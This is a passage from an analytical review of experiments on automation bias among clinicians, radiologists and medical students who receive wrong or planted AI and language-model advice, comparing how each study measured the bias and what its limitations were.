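| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. Clinicians apparently took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the hidden ones. Either way, the result resembles an omission error, even though the system displayed a message that it was giving no advice. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers knew the correct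 diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would let some through.

### How far experience protects clinicians

In the same experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. Accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 12 among those who had not. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the clinicians with prior experience were also older and more often physicians, so the cause of the differences is unclear.

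A small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gives cleaner evidence. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as normal, moderately experienced readers 60.0% and very experienced readers 63.3%. When readers saw the AI's false alarm, the figure fell to 23.3% for inexperienced readers and 46.7% for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

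Because the groups did equally well alone, better unaided reading can't easily explain why the experienced readers resisted the wrong advice. But each percentage is based on 30 readings, which implies three readers per group and ten scans, so three unusually stubborn experts could have produced the result. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrong-advice cases wrong.

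Pathologists show a similar tendency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. An assessor using confidence as a sign of reliance would therefore need to know whether a clinician reported it before or after seeing the advice.

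Rosbach and colleagues also report an automation bias rate of about 7%, the share of all AI-aided estimates that went from right to wrong after wrong advice. The same wide denominator gave Goddard's doctors their lowest rate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. With 28 people and 20 images, the 7% comes to roughly 40 harmful switches. Some of these may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who puts an image at 27% one week could easily put it at 23% two weeks later, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

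### An error that shows only in the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied an error that no single case can reveal, whereas each case in the image experiments contains the clue to the error. They report results for 223 physicians from an online survey platform, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified the patients by how sensitive they were to a new drug, 30 as high and 30 as low. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

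The classification was uninformative because patients with either label had the same chance of recovery. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it had no effect in either. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

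| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, patients missed out on a useful drug because of the label. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients.

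Detecting this kind of error takes a different skill from spotting a false mark on a scan. A single "high" patient who stays ill after treatment doesn't prove the error, since 30% of treated patients stay ill. The physician has to treat some patients, leave others untreated, and compare recovery rates across many of them. Physicians in the second experiment had the evidence to do this, since they left about 25 of their 60 patients untreated on average, and roughly 18 of those would have recovered anyway. A test with planted errors in individual cases would not measure whether a clinician can notice that a tool is failing over weeks of use.

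The final ratings are better evidence of a failure to learn than the treatment rates, which include the first few patients, when following the label was reasonable. The label still shifted the final ratings by about 20 points, but it probably doesn't explain the whole error in the second experiment. Ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting how often untreated ones did. Only the difference in ratings between the two labels can be attributed to the classification.

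Vinas and colleagues partly defend the physicians, arguing that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that these physicians had no knowledge of the invented disease to set against the label. It is also unclear whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI, because no group received the same labels from a human source. The physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict whom they treated in the first experiment. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors. A sample of 105 may have been too small to detect such an effect.

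### Why these effects cannot be pooled or ranked

The main results differ greatly, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Comparison or denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct BI-RADS category | Cases with right suggestions | 37 to 60 points lower |
| Gaube and colleagues | Accepting right diagnoses, rejecting wrong ones | Cases with right advice | About 40 points lower |
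| Jabbour and colleagues (2023) | Correct yes-or-no diagnoses | No AI | 11.3 points lower |
| Jabbour and colleagues (2025) | Correct treatment decisions | No AI, same subset of conditions | 12 points lower |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right estimates that became wrong | All AI-aided estimates | About 7% |
| Vinas and colleagues | Patients who got the drug | Patients with the other label | 34 and 42 points apart |

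These experiments measure bias differently, so their results don't show that radiologists reading mammograms are five times as biased as hospital doctors diagnosing breathing problems. If Jabbour and colleagues had compared biased advice with standard advice in their 2023 experiment, as the mammography experiment compared wrong advice with right, their result would have been 14.2 points instead of 11.3. The pathologists' 7% would be several times larger if the denominator included only cases where a harmful switch was possible. The experiments also define errors differently. A mammogram reader who is one category off is wrong, while a pathologist can move from 5% to 20% tumour cells and still be on the right side of the threshold.

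The experiments differ in their conditions as well as their measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In the annotation experiment it describes, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Corrections also took extra effort in the X-ray experiment, because physicians could accept a diagnosis with one answer but had to supply another if they rejected it.

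Simulated advice is still the best way to show that wrong advice causes errors. In practice, a model tends to make mistakes on unusual patients, whom doctors might misjudge anyway. When researchers choose the advice, they can show the same case to different doctors with right advice, wrong advice or none, so any consistent difference in the doctors' answers comes from the advice.

Such experiments can't show how much harm occurs in practice, because that depends on how often the real system is wrong. Based on the 2023 figures from Jabbour and colleagues, a tool that gave biased advice on 10% of patients and standard advice on the rest would raise accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. If 30% of the advice were biased, close to the error rate in the mammography experiment, accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. These estimates assume that clinicians behave the same way at both error rates,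 which they probably don't.

The experiments could also make people look either more or less careful than they are at work. The clinicians in the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues answered a 20-minute online survey for a $50 gift card, and no patient depended on the result. They might check more when they are responsible for a real patient, but less in a busy clinic. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for each image, pathologists relied more on the AI. They didn't make harmful switches more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

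## Trials in which doctors consult a language model that is sometimes wrong

In most of the image experiments, the advice was a label, a number or a mark on a scan, and participants could not avoid seeing it. A language model gives paragraphs of reasoning, some of which may be sound even when its diagnosis is wrong. The doctor also usually decides whether to consult it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases), using the usual references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT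 running GPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for 22 of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other 22. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by trained doctors.

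For each vignette, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice the physician had seen.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
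| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the 11.6- and 14.4-point differences between the raw averages.

The two rows overlap heavily because the registered marking scheme gives up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis and seems to give about 12 for everything else together. A reasonable but less accurate diagnosis earns 9, so 90.5% is an average mark, not the share of physicians who were right. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the most likely diagnosis only 2 points, about a tenth of the total. If the 18-point scheme produced the published scores, the raw averages imply that scores for the rest of the physicians' reasoning fell by only about 7 percentage points, so the errors evidently harmed the final choice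 of diagnosis more than the reasoning around it. Under the earlier weights, the overall gap would then have been about 8 percentage points instead of 11.6.

The averages also cover all six vignettes, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the flawed vignettes was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors did not lower the others' scores, the gap on the flawed vignettes among those who consulted it would be about 33 points.

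These estimates would be too high if the errors also affected physicians' answers on the other three vignettes. A physician who noticed ChatGPT's error on the second vignette might have rejected good advice on the fourth. That would also lower the group's score, but through under-reliance.

### What a group without AI would have shown

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so measuring its effect would require another trial in which researchers randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give both groups the same flawed advice.

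As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. The announcement of Qazi's talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) therefore misdescribes the 14-point gap as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians".

Related trials suggest very different scores for such a group. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, 58 trained physicians worked through up to six vignettes. Those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, while those who also had a language model scored 71.4%. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), American clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the assumptions above, physicians in the 2025 trial scored about 85% on a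 vignette with unmodified advice and 62% on one with a planted error, which is above the Pakistani score without AI but below the American one. Whether the flawed advice left them worse off than having no AI therefore depends on the missing baseline, and the vignettes and marking schemes may differ too much for either figure to serve as that baseline.

| Supposed score without AI | Effect of unmodified advice | Effect of flawed advice |
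|---|---|---|
| 43% | 42 points higher | 19 points higher |
| 62% | 23 points higher | None |
| 75% | 10 points higher | 13 points lower |

The published gap is the same in every row. In the top row, even flawed advice leaves physicians better off than no advice. This is possible because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis may still list useful findings and sensible tests. In the bottom row, flawed advice does harm, and physicians would be better off without ChatGPT if more than about 43% of its recommendations were flawed.

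A group without AI would also have shown whether the vignettes with planted errors were a fair test or simply too hard.

In this trial, the content of optional advice changed the decisions of doctors who had studied how such advice goes wrong. The researchers assigned the errors at random, so a difference in skill between the groups is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with only 22 doctors in each.

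### A traffic light on ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues then tested a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. This time both groups had access to the same flawed recommendations. One group therefore matched the flawed-advice group in the 2025 trial, while the other also saw extra information on the screen.

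The physicians in the nudge group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, as well as an accuracy rating and a coloured light beside each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the interval includes benefits too small to matter. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed vignettes, it was about 15 points on each.

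According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the nudge trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in a recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would turn it orange. Green required complete confidence from all three models, so in practice the useful signal was probably whether the light was red.

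It is unclear whether the physicians became better judges of ChatGPT's advice or just followed a second machine's signals. A physician who distrusted every recommendation with a red light would look discerning as long as the light was accurate, but without it might accept the next wrong recommendation as readily as before.

Obedience can't explain the whole improvement, though, because a red light indicates that a recommendation may be wrong but doesn't supply the right diagnosis, which carries most of the marks. The physicians still had to work that out or find it in a reference. Plausibly, they used the light to decide where to focus and then relied on their medical knowledge. That would benefit patients, but it is not evidence that the physicians had become better at spotting errors themselves.

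To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need cases in which the light is misleading. A physician with better judgment would catch some errors under an orange or green light and keep some good advice under a red one, while one who just followed the light would do neither. Researchers could also switch the light off after a few sessions and see whether the improvement lasts. The registration planned to compare the nudge's effect across colours, but that comparison can't show which explanation is right unless the light was sometimes wrong.

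The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the stated accuracy rate, because the nudge group saw both. The light probably had the larger effect, because it points to a particular recommendation. An accuracy rate is closer to the general warning in the prescribing experiment, where students who were warned still followed most of the false alarms.

The light may also work less well on errors that researchers did not plant. One of the three models was GPT-5.1, so ChatGPT was in effect helping to grade its own advice. Models from different companies also learn from similar material and may make the same mistake about a disease, whereas all of them may detect an error that a researcher writes into one recommendation. An orange or green light on a shared mistake could do harm by reassuring the doctor. Jabbour and colleagues saw a similar effect when clinicians apparently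 took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy.

### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

A more common safeguard is to show the sources behind an answer so that the doctor can check it. Chanda and colleagues studied this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks, then answers a question with links to the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. CORA's mistakes were genuine, and the invitation did not tell the physicians to expect any.

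The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without CORA to 82.6% with it. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. Only one physician did worse with CORA, so an examiner looking only at total scores would have seen almost no cause for concern.

Only 17 of the 23 harmful changes followed wrong advice from CORA. The other 6 must have happened when CORA had also given the right answer, so automation bias can't explain them. They may have been slips or second thoughts. In 44 other decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and none ended with the right answer, even though CORA's sources could have exposed the mistake. Some of these decisions would probably have stayed wrong anyway.

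What the physicians thought of the sources made a large difference:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians who saw no support were reluctant to accept CORA's advice (signal-detection criterion c of about 0.9), while those who saw support were inclined to accept it (c of about −0.6). Those who saw support were no better at telling right advice from wrong and may have been worse (d′ of about 0.3, compared with 1.0), although the small numbers make that difference uncertain.

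Chanda and colleagues argue that a source that is about the right disease or drug but does not establish the answer makes a wrong answer look verified. The results fit this explanation, but the direction of cause is unclear. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged the sources more generously. The study did not assign good and bad sources at random, and no group saw the answers without sources. Some of the improvement in accuracy could also have come from considering the question a second time.

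Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were discriminating in their reliance on the model, because physicians with automation bias would have kept almost none of their right answers when given wrong advice. That standard is too strict, because a physician who gives up a right answer when a wrong one comes with an irrelevant citation shows automation bias, even if the same physician resists other wrong advice.

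Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a model's answer and once more after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first or was worse, and the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The physicians tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor, which suggests that many sensed a problem but could not correct it. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with one confidence interval for the odds ratio running from 6 to more than 5,800.

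### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

The order in which the physician and the model give their opinions could matter as much as what accompanies those opinions. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, to one of two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system and then saw its analysis. The system could also produce a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes and completed 254 in total.

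| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the model's score as 90%, which appears to be the median. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had recruited only enough physicians to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

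This seems to conflict with the usual advice that doctors should form their own view first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect appeared in both physicians and laypeople, and was particularly strong in physicians who saw the model's explanation first.

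The two findings are compatible. If a model outscores the doctors by 12 points, deferring to it will usually raise their scores, and an order that encourages deference will look good. The same order would lower their scores if the model were often wrong. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's advice or sort it into right and wrong, so their results provide little evidence about which order protects doctors better when the advice is bad.

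There is some evidence of harm among the physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8% of the total) and rose in 52. In 11 of the 12 cases, the score fell by one point out of 4. The other group gave no answer before seeing the analysis, so it is impossible to count how many of those physicians the model misled.

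The order in which the doctor and the model answered also changed the model's advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, but in only 3% when the model had. The model had instructions to analyse each case independently, yet it seems to have anchored on the doctor's answer. A doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis may therefore see the model repeat it with supporting arguments, and mistake this for an independent second opinion. The standard way to measure reliance is to ask the doctor for a first answer, which can bias the advice if the model sees that answer.

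### Separating the doctor from the interface

A test of safe use is supposed to measure the doctor, but scores in these trials also depended on what was on the screen. Another example is the earlier American trial that prompted Everett's, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which used the same vignettes and scoring with an ordinary version of GPT-4. Everett and colleagues report that access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' scores, even though the model alone did about as well as it did in the later trial. They credit their customised system for the difference. However, only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so differences between the physicians may also have contributed.

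If an interface raises every doctor's score by the same amount, an examiner can move the pass mark. It is harder to correct for an interface that helps some doctors more than others. Suppose that Dr A catches 5 of 10 planted errors with plain advice and 9 with a traffic light, while Dr B catches 7 either way. Dr B is the safer user at a hospital without the light, but Dr A is safer at a hospital with it. A certificate based on only one version would rank them wrongly for the other hospital.

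Nobody knows how often such reversals happen, because none of these trials gave the same doctors comparable errors in several interfaces. A fairly simple experiment could find out by giving each doctor matched sets of right and wrong advice in plain text, with citations and with a warning light, in random order. If the doctors who did best with one version also did best with the others, the score would reflect something about the doctor that carries over between tools. If the ranking changed a lot, an examiner could certify a doctor only for a particular system and would need to retest the doctor after a major redesign.

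The examiner would also have to decide how freely candidates can interact with the model. In the nudge trial, the researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance so that skill at prompting could not affect the results. This makes the test the same for everyone, but candidates can't question the model. One of Everett's physicians noticed that the model had said a patient had a fever, which the vignette didn't support, and got it to correct itself. A test with fixed advice can show whether a candidate rejects such a claim, but not whether they can get the model to correct it. Candidates can show that skill with a live model, but they no longer sit the same test. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different diagnoses for the same vignette, so one candidate might face a serious error while the next gets correct advice.

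Optional advice creates a similar problem, because a candidate who never consults it can't follow a planted error. If the examiner makes everyone read the advice, the test measures how candidates handle errors, but not whether they know when to consult it.

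## Studies of medical students and residents

Writers on medical education often warn that learners are more prone to automation bias than experienced doctors. In the editorial *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, Nguyen (2024) argues that students and residents grew up with digital technology and adopt it readily, and that they have little experience and little confidence in their own skills. These reasons are plausible, but the editorial has no data comparing learners with anyone else.

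Its sources don't settle the question either. Nguyen cites two experiments for the claim that learners tend to assume AI is always right. The participants were all medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, and all qualified general practitioners in Goddard's. Nguyen also gives 86.6% and 58.8% as the error rates with wrong and correct alerts. Lyell and colleagues reported that, compared with scenarios without alerts, wrong alerts increased the number of prescribing errors by 86.6% and correct alerts reduced it by 58.8%.

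Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, repeat the claim that junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, attributes such warnings about less experienced learners to viewpoint articles and surveys. To test the claim, researchers have to give learners and experienced clinicians the same wrong advice.

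### Learners and experienced clinicians on the same task

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. Each participant classified 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind them. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses they believed came from an AI. One of the researchers had written these diagnoses, 18 of them right and 3 wrong. The table covers the three images with wrong advice.

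| Clinical experience | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with wrong advice | Right first answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | About 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | About 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | About 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | About 47% |

The last column is calculated from a ratio that Hedman and colleagues call automation bias, which appears to be the number of right answers given up divided by the number kept. It was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. A ratio of 0.9 means that these doctors gave up nearly half of their right answers. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, more than in any other group, because they had the most right answers to lose. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group, because they count only ratios above 1 as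 a sign of being misled.

Students gave up right answers 11 points more often than the most experienced doctors, but this difference could easily be chance because it is based on only about 77 right first answers from students and 57 from those doctors. Across all participants, 9% of right answers became wrong even when the AI agreed with them, so wrong advice did not cause every change.

If students simply trusted the machine more, they should also have gained more from its right advice. They didn't. By the same kind of calculation, students corrected about 48% of their errors when the AI was right, compared with about 60% for the most experienced doctors. This looks more like difficulty in judging the advice than like greater deference. (Low confidence might contribute, but the paper's tables disagree about whether the students or the newest doctors were less sure of their answers.)

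Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, found a clearer difference between students and qualified radiographers in willingness to change an answer. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants answered alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and then its verdict. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. After seeing the verdict, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3%.

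The groups differed less in their recorded answers than in these self-descriptions. When the AI was wrong, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Pooling all the decisions instead of averaging across examinations gives falls of about 6 and 4 points. Only 53 student decisions and 39 by qualified radiographers followed a wrong verdict, too few to be confident that the groups differed. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among qualified radiographers, so students changed their minds more often without benefiting more.

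Differences are larger when the groups are further apart in medical knowledge. Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics describes an experiment in which laypeople's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 21% when a language model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students did the same task, and the researchers found that resistance to wrong explanations increased with clinical experience. But experienced physicians usually also know more medicine than students, so the comparison can't separate the effect of years of practice from the effect of knowledge.

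### Students facing wrong explanations and wrong answers

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 students who knew very little about the cases and had not yet started their main clinical rotations. They randomly assigned the students to three equal groups and gave them all 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group had no explanations, another had correct AI explanations, and the third had misleading ones, which often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

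According to the news site EndoAI (2026), students without explanations got 21% of the questions right, while those with correct explanations got 23%. Students given misleading explanations scored significantly below 21%. If the questions had five options, as licensing questions usually do, guessing would have given 20%, so the students had almost no knowledge of their own to check the explanations against.

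Correct explanations helped surprisingly little. Deference alone doesn't explain the whole result, because students who followed every explanation should have done very well with the correct ones, unless those explanations left the answer unclear. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that AI assistance made students more confident, and that those given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Such students would be less likely to ask a supervisor for help. The trial is good evidence of harm to novices because it compared students' actual answers with those of a group without AI, but it included no experienced doctors for comparison.

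Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, showed 148 final-year medical students at Imperial College London GPT-3.5's answers to ten old exam questions, five of which it had answered wrongly. During a revision lecture in January 2024, the students judged whether each answer was right and stated what information they needed to decide. On the median question, 61% judged the answer correctly. The figure dropped to 56% when Waldock and colleagues excluded students whose justifications were vague or inaccurate.

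The results for individual questions point away from automation bias. On average, 29% of the students who responded accepted a wrong answer, while 43% rejected a right one. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, meaning the students had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about 0.2, meaning they leaned slightly towards rejection.

The students were probably more suspicious than they would be at work, because the question "Did GPT-3.5 answer this question correctly?" suggested that the answer might be wrong. The response rate also fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, and the students who stayed may have been the better ones. Waldock and colleagues describe the skill as judging an answer's value for the safe care of a patient, but the students judged only whether the answer was correct and did not have to decide what to do for a patient.

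Waldock and colleagues conclude that doctors need adequate knowledge of a subject before they can appraise a model's answers, and that 56% of the students demonstrated such knowledge. The view is sensible, but they did not measure knowledge separately and instead inferred it from how well the students judged the answers. The finding that pathology and case-based teaching helped most is weaker still, because it comes from students' own opinions, and only 57% of them answered that question.

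Students can also be too sceptical of a chatbot. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey from Saudi Arabia, describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received diagnostic feedback labelled as ChatGPT's. The students' weight of advice was well below the average in earlier research on advice-taking, and standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong made no meaningful difference to their diagnoses. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave the advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. These results count against the idea that people who grew up with technology believe whatever it produces.

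### A chatbot in a second-year course

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied 185 second-year medical students during a pilot teaching exercise. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after getting access to the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced their reasoning. Hayden and colleagues scored the rankings against predefined criteria.

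Accuracy rose overall (P < .001). It improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done worst at first gained the most. Some of this would be expected without AI, because those students had the most room to improve and some had probably just been unlucky the first time. The study had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from a second attempt.

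Students whose accuracy fell and students whose accuracy rose both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students couldn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which would be consistent with automation bias. But the rating measured how much influence the students felt, not whether they thought it was good. A student who moved a diagnosis up the list because of the chatbot, and then rated the chatbot as influential, was reporting accurately.

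The change in rankings measures behaviour, and the rankings got worse for 26 students (14%). Calling this automation bias would require knowing that the chatbot gave those students bad advice. The study's abstract mentions no planted errors and doesn't separate right advice from wrong. Some of the 26 may have misread good advice or wrongly second-guessed themselves. A larger version of the study could save the conversations, mark each piece of advice as right or wrong, and use several cases instead of one. It could also give some students a second attempt without AI.

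### Looking again and being reassured

A trainee who changes an answer after seeing AI output may have noticed something new in the case or may simply have accepted the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked residents which of these explained their changes. Ten radiology residents in Romania, with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, rated 223 breasts from 112 mammography examinations without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with their earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI system, and could change the rating or their confidence in it.

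They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 moved closer to the rating that two expert radiologists had agreed on and 80 moved further away. In another 325 readings, the residents kept their rating but changed their confidence. They had to choose a reason for each change from a short list:

| Reason given | Rating changed | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
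| Trust in AI over initial judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

When the AI marks a finding the resident overlooked, the resident can look at that part of the image again and decide whether anything is there. This is useful even if the AI is often wrong, because a second look can expose a false mark. When the AI only agrees with the resident, it gives them nothing specific to check, so any added confidence isn't based on new information about the breast.

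In this study, the share of readings that residents made with high confidence (4 or 5 out of 5) rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents did improve on the most important cases. Among breasts that the experts found suspicious enough to put in the categories where doctors consider a biopsy, the share that residents also put there rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no loss of agreement on the others.

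The reasons residents gave need some caution. The list had no option for "the AI agreed with me", so residents who felt reassured by agreement may have chosen "trust in AI over initial judgement" even though they had kept their judgement. People may also misremember why they changed their minds, or choose the reason that sounds more diligent. Eye-tracking would have shown whether residents looked again. The ratings are evidence of behaviour, but the reasons and confidence scores are self-reported. The study also had no second reading without the AI, so it can't show how much of any change was due to the AI.

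Residents were particularly likely to lower their ratings when the AI found nothing, with 67 downgrades and 12 upgrades in those readings. The AI had analysed only the standard two-dimensional mammograms, whereas the residents could also see tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. The lack of an AI finding was therefore a poor reason to dismiss something visible only in those layers. Some of the downgrades may have been omission errors, but the researchers planted no errors and had no biopsy results to confirm them.

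### A year of supervised use

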